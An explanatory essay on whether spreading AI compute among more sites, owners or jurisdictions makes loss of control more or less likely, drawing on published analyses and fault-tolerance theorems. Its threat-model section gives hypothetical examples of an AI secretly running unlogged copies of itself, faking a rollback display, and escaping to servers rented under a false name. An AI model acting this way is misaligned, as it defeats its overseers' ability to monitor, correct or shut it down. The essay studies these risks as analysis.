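# Whether Spreading Out AI Compute Makes Loss of Control More or Less Likely

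## AI compute, the ways it can be spread, and what loss of control means

AI compute is the world's stock of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A handful of companies own most of it, and much of it sits in buildings large enough to see in satellite photographs. People who worry that humanity could lose control of advanced AI disagree about whether this concentration is a danger or a safeguard. Some argue that it gives a would-be dictator, or an AI with its own aims, a single target to seize, so compute should be spread out. Others answer that a government can monitor and switch off only the machines it can find, and that scattered machines are harder to find. The two camps can easily misunderstand each other, because "spreading out" can mean at least four different changes and "loss of control" at least five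 different disasters.

### What it takes to train a model and what it takes to run one

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles many of the public figures on the subject, puts the 2022 price of one well-known model, Nvidia's H100, at $34,000. It puts the power draw of a single chip at full load at about 1,000 watts, the same as a running microwave oven. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* database counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as 2.3 million. The unit compares only peak arithmetic speed, so it is a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

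To train a model, chips process a vast amount of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at its task. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes one common arrangement, in which many copies of the model each process a slice of the data, update their own weights and then pool the results. Pooling needs very fast links, which is why developers have traditionally put all the chips in one place. Inference means running the finished model. The chips load the weights, which now stay fixed, and compute an answer to a question.

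Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that only a few can then run it. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett concludes that restraining training is much easier than restraining use. Once a dangerous model exists, it can run on clusters far smaller than those that would have to be monitored to enforce a limit on training, and a state might have no way to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

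Dispersal hinders training a frontier model more than it hinders running one. If the owner of 100,000 chips in one building sold them in lots of 100 to a thousand buyers in a thousand towns, no single buyer could train a frontier model. The buyers could train one only by pooling their chips over the internet, using methods that let distant machines exchange far less data during training. But each buyer could run a finished model, probably in several copies, if they obtained the weights.

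A few chips can run one copy of an AI, but some uses need a great many copies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, serves around a billion people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company ended 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half of its compute that year for inference. Kryś and colleagues point out that running even a freely available model at scale takes hardware that mostly sits in large clusters and costs more than most can pay. An AI could therefore keep itself running on a few chips, but would need far more to do the work of a million people.

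### Who holds AI compute, and where it is

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, and Google owned roughly a quarter of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were running, assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold. With a six-month lag, the figure would be 12 million.

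Ownership of AI compute is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Epoch's central estimates for the compute used by the five leading developers (those two, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than half of what was running. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems such as those behind social media feeds, and other uses.

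AI compute is also unevenly distributed across countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

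As of November 2026, the largest single AI data center by electrical power is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at 946 megawatts, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the most computing power, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

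Even the largest sites each hold a small share of the world's AI compute. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the biggest at around 300,000 H100-equivalents each, less than 2% of a world total of 15.7 million. That may be slightly low, since a later Epoch AI table lists New Carlisle at 470,000 in the same month, which would make its share 3%. The largest site's share is probably rising, because the record for site size has doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year, while the latest annual growth figure for total compute, in Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, is 2.6-fold. Together, the big sites hold a large part of the total. The 96 that Epoch AI tracks contain an estimated 46% of the AI compute in operation as of December 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%, according to its *Methodology*.

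Shares of the world total can mislead. A site with 3% of the world's AI compute holds several times as many chips as Barnett's upper figure for the number needed to train a frontier model. Barnett similarly argues that even if most chips remain easy to track, there could be enough untracked ones for a training run that nobody monitors.

### Four kinds of dispersal

Spreading out AI compute can mean having more sites, more owners, more legal jurisdictions, or more people with a say in running and stopping the hardware. These often go together, but each can change without the others.

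Google's compute is spread across many sites but is dispersed little in other ways. Epoch's table lists more than a dozen Google data centres, from Oregon to Ohio, all under one company and one national government. Google's management could give orders to all of them, even though a flood in Omaha would leave the others running.

Anthropic's position is nearly the reverse. It rents chips from Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, another Memphis site, from SpaceX. It therefore trains and runs its models on hardware that belongs to several owners, and much of that hardware is in one country. Each owner could presumably withdraw its own share but not the rest.

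One company's chips can be spread across jurisdictions. Oracle owns the chips at a very large site in Abilene, Texas, and at a much smaller one on the Indonesian island of Batam. Indonesian law governs the building in Batam, but American law still governs Oracle, so moving chips abroad can add a second government's authority without removing the first's. In the United Arab Emirates, the owner and the user are also different companies, as an Emirati company, G42, owns a site under construction that OpenAI will use.

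The authority to run or stop the hardware is the hardest of the four to see from outside. Microsoft owns the Fairwater site in Atlanta, and both Microsoft and OpenAI use it. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI gets part of the revenue from the chips that do this work but has no operational control over them. So two copies of the same model can run in the same country on chips with the same owner, with OpenAI in charge of one and Microsoft in charge of the other. The terms of these rentals are often secret, so outsiders usually can't tell who could shut down a given data hall against whose wishes. Authority can also be spread deliberately without moving any chips, for example by requiring several parties to approve a training run.

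In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues complained that people use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, and proposed separate definitions. In *distributed training*, a central entity coordinates physically distant pools of compute working on one model. In *decentralised training*, a community contributes the compute without a central coordinator. "Distributed" used to mean only that the work ran on more than one chip, but every frontier model now needs thousands, so the old sense no longer distinguishes one frontier training run from another.

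They sort real cases by how many parties contribute compute and at how many locations. One company, xAI, trained its model Grok 3 at a single location. OpenAI was also the only party behind GPT-4.5 but trained it at several locations, which makes it distributed. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips from many contributors on different continents. They put only a question mark for the fourth combination, in which many parties put their chips in one place.

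The same distinction applies to hardware as to training. Distributed compute is hardware that one owner coordinates across many sites, which may all be in one jurisdiction. Decentralised compute is hardware that many owners contribute with no central coordinator, so it spreads ownership and authority as well as sites, and usually spans several jurisdictions. It is still partly an aspiration, since Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system had become fully decentralised. A network of volunteers may still depend on a single server to combine everybody's updates, or on an organisation that assigns work to each chip, and whoever runs that server or organisation could stop the training.

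### Loss of control and five ways to arrive at it

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and the people responsible cannot correct or stop them. If a model deletes a customer's files and its developer takes it offline an hour later, the developer has not lost control of it. A model that does what people want also falls outside the definition, even if nobody could switch it off, though people would have no remedy if its behavior changed.

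Five threats lead to that state by different routes.

*Human capture* happens when a person, a faction or a state takes over AI compute and uses it to seize power. For example, a defence minister who has just lost an election could send troops to three data centres and force the engineers to remove the model's refusal to plan arrests. By the next morning, the minister could have AI systems that can do more analysis and hacking than the rest of the government combined and cannot resign as human staff could.

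In a *takeover from inside*, a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, gains control of its own developer's compute. For example, a company might let its model schedule the jobs on its largest cluster, and the model might start running unlogged copies of itself alongside them. If the engineers then tried to restore an older version, their screens might show that they had succeeded, but they couldn't trust this because the model wrote the software that displays it.

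*Escape* means that an AI runs on hardware no responsible party controls. For example, a model with internet access might copy its weights to servers rented under a false name and pay for them by writing code for strangers. If its developer finds out a week later and shuts down its own data centre, the copy keeps running on the rented servers.

The *reckless developer* is one of many, and trains or releases a dangerous system that the others would have held back. For example, five laboratories might notice that a training method produces models that deceive their testers, and drop it. A sixth, short of money and behind its rivals, might use the method anyway and put the weights online.

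*Gradual loss of influence* happens in many steps, none of them decisive. For example, a city might hand its benefit claims to AI systems, then its budget, then its planning decisions, each time because the systems do the job better than the clerks did. Twenty years later, the council would still vote, but nobody in the city government could run the city for a week without the AI systems.

The five differ in the hardware they need. The reckless developer needs enough chips for a training run, unless it starts from somebody else's finished model. An escaped copy can start with the few chips needed for inference. Human capture and takeover from inside both involve seizing compute that an owner is already running. Gradual loss of influence involves no seizure, and it fits the definition awkwardly. The people in charge cannot stop the systems because too much depends on them, but each system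 may be doing exactly what somebody asked.

One threat can also lead to another. A copy that escapes from one company might later help a general, or a reckless release might supply the model that later takes over its owner's cluster.

In human capture, people rather than an AI take control, and the systems obey their captor. Some definitions of loss of control exclude this because they require AI systems to operate outside anyone's control, and the minister in the example does control them. It counts under the broader definition because the lawful owners and officials can no longer correct or stop the systems, which act against the wishes of almost everybody except the captor.

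Whether the definition of loss of control includes human capture matters because the case for dispersal relies heavily on that threat. Of the five threats, it is the most directly connected with concentration. A captor has to get control of the hardware or the people who run it, and when five companies own 71% of the stock, there are few companies to target. Kryś and colleagues, who take no side on whether decentralising AI is good overall, list relief from harmful concentrations of power among its possible benefits. If the definition excludes human capture, advocates of dispersal lose their clearest example and have to rely mainly on takeover from inside and gradual loss of influence, where linking the number of owners to the size of the danger takes a longer argument.

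## The arguments for spreading compute and for keeping it together

People who want to spread AI compute have at least three reasons. Some want thousands of hardware owners to train and own models jointly, which would end the race between a few companies. Some fear that having a single developer would make a coup easier. Others expect AI to make most people economically unnecessary, and want them to own some of it before that happens. The main argument for keeping compute together is that governments can more easily see and stop what is done with it. All of these arguments have premises that only evidence about machines or institutions can settle, and the lists below mark them as open.

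### A model with thousands of owners

Alexander Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes a network in which anyone can contribute chips to a training run and receive a share of the finished model in proportion to the work those chips did. The network would split the weights among its members' machines, with spare copies of every piece. Shareholders could use the model or sell access to it. Long has a stake in the idea, as the founder and chief executive of Pluralis Research, one of several start-ups that have raised money to develop decentralised training. The argument runs as follows:

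1. Frontier models cost so much to train that only a handful of companies and states can make them, and the race between these few pushes each to neglect safety.
2. A network that pays its members in shares can gather more compute than any single company. (Open.)
3. Such a network can train a frontier model over ordinary internet connections, even if some members are unreliable or malicious. (Open.)
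4. No group of members can extract a working copy of the weights for less than it would cost to train the model again, so everybody has to follow the network's rules for using or changing it. (Open.)
5. Developers will do better by joining the network than by competing with it, so they will stop racing. (Open.)
6. The members share decisions about the model and publish its data and training methods, so users can look for hidden dangers.

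Conclusion: frontier models from such a network are less dangerous than frontier models from a few companies.

The claim about the amount of compute is based on Bitcoin, a digital currency whose network pays people to run computers. According to Long, Bitcoin mining drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. Unpaid volunteers have never supplied nearly as much compute. Folding@home, a project that uses people's home computers for medical research, peaked in 2020 at about 1/300 of the calculating speed of those chips.

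The comparison with Bitcoin is out of date. The New Carlisle site alone now has more than four times the power that Long gave for Meta's chips, so Bitcoin's 2022 power figure is only about 17 times that of the largest single site. Bitcoin miners also mostly use machines that do only one kind of calculation and can't train a model. Their example shows how much hardware people will buy if somebody pays them to run it, but not that they have hardware that can train AI.

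The claim about racing is even weaker, because two paid networks could race each other just as two companies do. Kryś and colleagues also expect the big cloud companies to keep their lead, because these companies can quickly adopt any technique that improves decentralised training. If so, the largest developers would gain little by joining a network. Publishing a model's data and methods also helps less than Long suggests, since engineers who know exactly how they trained a model can still fail to predict what it will do.

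Long calls one serious danger in the proposal the No-Off Problem. If a company's model behaves dangerously, a few managers can have the servers unplugged, but the network has no such managers. Its model keeps running as long as the machines still online can hold it, so nearly everyone would have to leave within a short time to stop it. Members who earn money from the model have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace anyone who leaves. A model that was good at persuading people could also get them to add more machines.

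Outsiders might still be able to ruin a training run by joining it and submitting false results. This could work if the network relies on spot checks and on deposits that cheats forfeit, because a government could afford to lose many deposits. If someone invents an efficient way to check all the work, the network becomes safer from vandals, but the government loses this way of stopping a run in an emergency. Long thinks the only option left might then be physical, such as disrupting the communications infrastructure. Submitting false results also has no effect on a finished model, which no longer takes in training results.

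Long calls the No-Off Problem the scheme's most significant long-term risk but still concludes that the scheme would reduce risk overall. Long gives no estimate to support this conclusion. The scheme helps mainly if the danger is human capture or a reckless developer, and it increases risk if the shared model is misaligned.

### Whether owning the chips means controlling the model

A network with thousands of owners can still have a few dominant ones. Each member's share of the model depends on how much compute it contributes, and Long accepts that members with more compute would have more influence. Large companies could join too. If every owner of AI compute in the world contributed in proportion to its holdings at the end of 2025, the five largest would have 71% of the model, the same as their share of the compute. Gaming computers and other consumer hardware would lower that figure, but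 Kryś and colleagues left estimates of how much of that hardware a network could gather to future work.

Shares could also become more concentrated after training. Long wants them to be transferable so that members can sell access, but this would also let a rich buyer accumulate shares and any votes attached to them. The deposits that make spot checks work also favour members with money to lock up. The network could instead give each member one vote, but then a company could register ten thousand members, and large contributors would have less reason to contribute chips.

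So wide ownership of hardware gives wide control of the model only if holdings start and stay fairly equal. Even then, Long's scheme would let members share control over changes to the model but leave them almost no power to stop it. A majority could block a change, but it could fail to shut the model down if the minority's machines were enough to hold the weights. How large that minority must be depends on how many spare copies the network keeps.

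### Coups and economic dependence

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, worry about a narrower danger. Their *AI-enabled coups* (2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. The link to the number of developers is clearest in an earlier research note, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Together they give this argument:

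1. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do enough of their work that a small group would no longer need them. (Open.)
3. If one project has the only systems of this kind, its leaders can keep the best ones for themselves. They can also more easily give a model a secret loyalty, because few outsiders have the skill to find it.
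4. Rival projects have the skill and the motive to expose each other, and competition forces them to sell their best systems instead of hoarding them. (Open.)

Conclusion: a coup is more likely with one project than with several.

This argument supports having more owners and decision-makers, but not more sites, since spreading one project's data halls across fifty towns would leave it with the same leaders and the same opportunity to hide a loyalty. It doesn't require thousands of owners, because three or four capable rivals might be enough to expose a plot, provided that they don't answer to the same plotter. Forethought expects the American government to work closely with AGI projects however many there are, but points out that there is only one President, whose attention is limited, so each project would be tied more closely to the government if there were fewer of them.

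One reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. If so, human capture makes AI takeover from inside more likely, and measures that prevent coups also reduce that risk somewhat.

The third argument concerns gradual loss of influence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AI with a state that lives off oil or minerals and neglects its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work. Drago is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, a start-up working on privacy-preserving AI. In outline:

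1. States and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need their labour and taxes.
2. AI that can replace most labour will remove that need. (Open.)
3. People whom nobody needs cannot rely on laws alone to protect them, because those in power lose the incentive to keep such laws.
4. If many people own and direct AI, they will keep an income and some bargaining power. (Open.)

Conclusion: AI, including the means to train and run it, should be in many hands.

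Drago and Laine therefore oppose plans to lock down the leading laboratories or merge them into a national project. They want open models, training across scattered machines and, eventually, a powerful AI chip in every home. They accept that this would also help terrorists and rogue AIs, and they want governments to fund defences first against threats such as engineered pandemics and cyberattacks.

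They also dispute the common view that a rogue AI is least likely to take over if one careful actor does all the development. They concede that if a rogue AI could improve itself at enormous speed, all that would matter is preventing one from arising. But they think slower improvement is more likely, and that a rogue AI would then have a harder time taking over if everybody else had capable AI too. The answer depends heavily on the speed of improvement, and also on whether the other systems stay on their owners' side, since they would be no help if they shared the rogue's faults.

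Putting a chip in every home might not do much to balance power, because large companies could still afford much more capable AI than households could. Whether this would let them dominate everyone else depends on whether extra intelligence brings increasing or diminishing returns, and Drago and Laine know of no general argument either way. Running models at home also costs more than running them in a data centre, which keeps its chips busy by pooling requests from many users. As a stopgap, Drago and Laine suggest technology that would let people rent chips in a data centre without the operator being able to read their work, though the operator could still cut them off.

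### Why governments can control chips more easily than software

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The three lead authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the University of Cambridge. Several of the other sixteen also had ties to OpenAI, and in a summary for GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, call it healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers. The argument has four steps:

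1. To govern AI, a government has to control at least one of the things that go into it or come out of it, such as data, algorithms, chips and trained models.
2. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and models, but nobody can copy a chip.
3. AI chips are detectable (large clusters fill big buildings and draw a lot of power), excludable (someone can physically keep them from a user), quantifiable (their number and speed are easy to measure) and the product of very few suppliers. (Open, if owners scatter them.)
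4. The most dangerous systems need a great deal of compute. (Open.)

Conclusion: governments can use compute to see who is developing powerful AI, to direct resources towards safer uses and to enforce rules.

Dispersal would damage some of these properties much more than others, and detectability most of all. A hundred chips draw about 100 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity and too little for a satellite to pick out. Exclusion would take much more work, since a government that can take 100,000 chips from one company with one court order might need a thousand orders if the chips had a thousand owners. The chips would be as easy to measure as before, but someone could split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. The concentration of suppliers would not change. A manufacturer that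 makes most of the world's AI chips can keep a list of its customers whether it has ten or ten thousand, although it may not learn where the chips go after that.

The premise that dangerous systems need a lot of compute already has exceptions. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can but took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. They conclude that compute is the wrong tool for regulating small specialised models, because limits strict enough to catch the harmful ones would also catch many harmless ones.

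Sastry and colleagues do not say that compute should stay in a few hands. They list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, and they discuss redistributing AI development across and within countries as one possible use of compute governance. The fact that governments can govern compute does not by itself mean that they should keep it concentrated.

### What governments could not undo

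Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, takes that step:

1. Governments may one day decide that they have to slow or halt AI development.
2. A halt will last only if the major powers can verify that their rivals are complying, and for that they must be able to find the chips.
3. The more chips there are in the hands of small or secretive owners, the likelier it is that untracked ones suffice for a dangerous training run. (Open.)
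4. Some of the changes that would defeat a halt are irreversible, and governments will get no clear warning before they happen. (Open.)

Conclusion: governments should keep compute concentrated and traceable now, even if they don't yet want a halt.

Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint, and judges how reversible each would be.

| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
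|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep getting more efficient; a new and much cheaper kind of AI appears; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; someone releases an AI that can run and spread without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of chip production; methods for training across many sites improve; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes, such as the spread of AI development to more countries, make agreement harder |
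| Reversible | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations |

These are one researcher's judgements and are not derived from data, but they help locate the disagreement. The top row covers only ideas and software, while the pathways that involve scattered hardware are all in the middle row. Barnett is more pessimistic about hardware in the text than in the table, writing that widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible.

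Scattered hardware matters to Barnett mainly because it could lead someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model, which is almost impossible to reverse. In Barnett's scheme, either untracked chips or better methods for training across sites could directly cause this. More efficient algorithms increase the danger. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An untracked cluster with a tenth of the compute needed today would therefore be big enough in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one. If a government let small clusters spread because they were harmless at the time, they could become dangerous without any new chips.

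Barnett advises limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and letting them rent chips remotely instead. This is fairly similar to the rented privacy that Drago and Laine accept as a stopgap, because under both arrangements people would use AI on machines they don't own. Barnett wants governments to keep the power to cut these users off, but Drago and Laine expect governments to abuse it.

### Whether the power to shut down is the power to capture

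Heim and colleagues share some of that fear, warning that regulators, governments and companies could all abuse centralised control over compute, and that attempts to govern compute could entrench authoritarian regimes. If the only government that can shut down a dangerous AI is also the one best placed to seize it, concentrating compute protects people from the AI but leaves them exposed to that government.

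To stop a data centre, a government has to cut off its electricity and keep it off, but to use one it needs working chips, the model's weights, and either cooperative staff or a model that obeys. A government could therefore have the power to black out every site in the country without being able to use any of them to plan an arrest.

But a government might be able to choose which sites to black out. If five companies had equal amounts of compute and one was loyal to the president, closing the other four on a safety pretext would raise the loyal company's share of the compute in operation from 20% to 100%, without soldiers seizing any chips. The threat of a blackout might be enough, because a company that would be ruined by one has a strong reason to hand over what the government asks for. The records inspectors use to locate every large cluster would also be useful to an army.

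Foreign inspectors might notice if a government let a favoured developer carry out a forbidden training run. They would be less help against a coup, because Barnett's plan for monitored data centres restricts training but lets existing models keep running unless they are catastrophically dangerous. A model doesn't have to be at the frontier to help plotters draw up lists of opponents.

A single authority that can shut down AI compute can use that power to seize control if it can choose whom to spare. It gains much less if it can only shut everyone down at once, though it can still threaten to do so. Heim and colleagues mention that several parties could share control of a cryptographic "start switch" for large training runs, so that no single authority makes the choice.

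### One project or several

Some analyses of centralised AI development don't fit on either side. RAND, an American policy institute, drew up eight scenarios for AGI and introduced them in *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves other countries trailing. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development altogether. "Centralised" here describes who develops AGI, so readers can infer little about where the chips are or whether anyone could switch them off. The first two scenarios also rank outcomes by national advantage, so a reader might prefer one because it favours their own country, without having a view on loss of control.

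Forethought asks whether the West should merge its AGI projects into one, and compares the options on racing, security against theft and concentration of power. Racing between Western companies would probably fall, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could restrain it and competition sometimes makes companies safer. Racing with China could rise or fall, because a merged project might build up a lead and use it to slow down later, or it might provoke China to merge its own projects and speed up. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also attract more serious attempts to steal its weights. Power would probably become more concentrated, and how much would depend on how well the project's checks and balances worked.

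Long's network spreads hardware among thousands of owners but centralises model development. It ends racing by getting everyone to work on the same model, much as a merged national project would. A flaw in that model would reach every member, and there might be no rival model good enough to expose it.

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very unclear. It thinks that how well the arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. Its guess also depends on how likely it thinks other disasters are. It puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who puts that chance at 50%, and expects one project to race less than several, could accept the rest of Forethought's analysis and still want a single project.

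## What fault tolerance theorems say about seizing and stopping a system

The dispute over whether to have one AI project or several is partly about numbers. Forethought wants enough rival projects that a plotter can't win them all over, while Barnett wants few enough chip owners that a government can find and stop every one. Computer scientists have studied both thresholds since about 1980 to build systems that keep working after some parts fail. Their theorems are about machines that exchange messages, but several also apply to companies or states that hold AI compute.

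Suppose ten companies each hold a tenth of a country's AI compute, and an attacker has a 5% chance of subverting any one of them, independently of the others. The attacker could be a general, a spy agency or an AI, and subverting a company means getting its chips to do what the attacker wants. Nobody has measured the real chance, so only the comparisons matter.

### How many holders an attacker needs

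This example assumes that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of subverting each of ten companies that hold AI chips. If any one company's chips are enough for a disaster, the attacker fails only when all ten companies resist. The chance of that is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the attacker succeeds about 40% of the time. If a single company held all the chips and was just as hard to subvert, the risk would be 5%. If the attacker needs at least six of the ten companies, the risk is only about 3 in a million.

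| Companies the attacker needs, out of ten | Chance that the attacker gets them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0003% |

With these numbers, splitting the chips among ten companies is worse than leaving them with one if the attacker needs one or two companies, and better if the attacker needs three or more.

The number of companies an attacker needs depends on the plan. A general who wants more computing power than everyone else combined has to capture six of the ten companies. A thief who wants to copy the weights of a model that all ten run has to break into only one, and a dangerous training run that fits on one company's chips needs only one willing company. So having more owners protects against large-scale human capture but makes escape and a reckless developer more likely. It also makes small-scale human capture more likely, because a plotter who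 needs only enough chips to draw up lists of opponents could get them from any of the ten owners.

The number of companies needed can also fall while ownership stays the same. At the slowest rate of software improvement that Barnett cites, a task that takes six companies' chips today would fit on one company's chips in less than two years, and the risk would rise from 3 in a million to 40%. This applies to tasks of fixed difficulty, such as designing a pathogen. A plotter who has to outmatch the other companies doesn't benefit in this way, because their software improves too.

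All of these figures assume that the companies fail independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of each company's 5% risk comes from a single cause that would subvert all ten at once, such as a flaw in software they all use. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The attacker then has at least a 1% chance of subverting six companies, more than 3,000 times the earlier figure, and adding more companies can't bring it below 1%. If the attacker needs only one company, the shared cause lowers the risk from 40% to 34%, because more of the failures happen together. How much risk real systems share would have to be measured.

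The 5% chance might also change with the number of owners. A single owner would attract more attacks, as Forethought points out, but could spend more on guards. For ten companies to be as safe as one against a thief who needs to succeed against only one of them, the thief's chance against each would have to be about 0.5%, a tenth of the chance against the single owner.

### When nobody means any harm

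If one holder is enough to cause a disaster, it can happen without an attacker. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who can each take a step that affects everybody, such as releasing a model's weights. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the release would do good, and each estimate contains an independent random error. A harmful release happens if even one agent's error is big enough to make it look good. If each of N agents makes that mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula gave 40% for the ten companies.

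The chance that at least one agent goes ahead grows quickly with the number of agents. In one example, the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it (one standard deviation), so each agent has a 16% chance of judging the release to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about half with four agents and 82% with ten. A developer who seems reckless may therefore just be the most optimistic of many careful people.

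Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Nobody could recall the rabbits once they had multiplied, and the same is true of published weights once people have copied them.

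As a group grows, its average estimate of an action's value tends to get more accurate, provided that its members' errors are independent, but its highest estimate gets further from the truth. When any member can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate. Under a majority vote it depends on the middle estimate instead, and in the model this works almost as well as leaving the decision to an all-knowing judge. Letting only one member decide also removes the bias towards action, even if that member is chosen for something irrelevant, such as height, but then no one corrects that member's errors. So a government could deal with the curse by leaving the chips with one company, but it would do better to have ten companies decide by majority vote.

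A vote works only if the losers comply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each carry out a project to cool the planet. One of them wants to take part in a vote on whether to proceed, but will go ahead whatever the result. A company with enough chips to train a model by itself could also ignore a vote, unless its chips cannot run without the other voters' approval.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* counters that people who acted alone have often been right, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past the curse may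 have offset too much deference to authority. The objection matters for human capture, since an engineer who exposes a coup plot against the wishes of everyone else in the company is also a unilateralist. It matters less for the release of weights, because later good decisions can't undo a mistaken release.

### Three parties and one traitor

If an attacker needs many companies, the honest ones can resist together only if they can agree on what to do while others are lying. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when such agreement is possible. They imagined generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and communicate by messenger. Engineers now say a component has a Byzantine fault when it sends false information or disrupts the system instead of just stopping.

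In the basic problem, one party sends an order to the others. All loyal recipients must follow the same order, and if the sender is loyal, they must follow the order it sent.

Three parties can't guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same order if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose company A sends an order, either "halt" or "run", to companies B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B receives "halt", but C tells B that A's order was "run". B can't tell whether C is lying or A is a traitor that sent them different orders. If A is loyal, B has to obey and halt, so it has to halt in either case. If A is the traitor and did send C "run", C has to keep running by the same reasoning, and the two loyal companies do opposite things.

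Adding a fourth company, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each pass on A's order to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If A is loyal and D is the traitor, B has at least two true versions, so it follows A's order. If A is the traitor, B, C and D are all loyal and truthfully pass on what they received, so all three have the same three versions and reach the same result.

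In general, n parties can withstand f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. The proof for larger groups reduces to the case of three. If nine companies could withstand three traitors, then three companies, each simulating three of the nine, could withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

The ten companies can therefore withstand three traitors. The attacker needs four to break the guarantee and, as the table shows, has a 0.1% chance of getting them, a fiftieth of the risk with a single owner. But to get this guarantee with the method that Lamport and colleagues give, the companies would have to exchange more than 3,000 messages to settle a single order, unless they combined some of them.

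Signatures that nobody can forge make the task easier. If A has to sign its orders, B and C can show each other the two contradictory messages and know that A is the traitor. They can then both apply a rule chosen in advance, such as halting. With signatures, the loyal parties can agree however many traitors there are, but only if messages arrive within a known time. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) proved that a group that doesn't know how long a message may take again needs 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors, even with signatures.

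Loyal companies can also agree on an unwise order. If A is a traitor and sends everyone the order "run", all the loyal companies keep running, which meets the theorem's definition of success.

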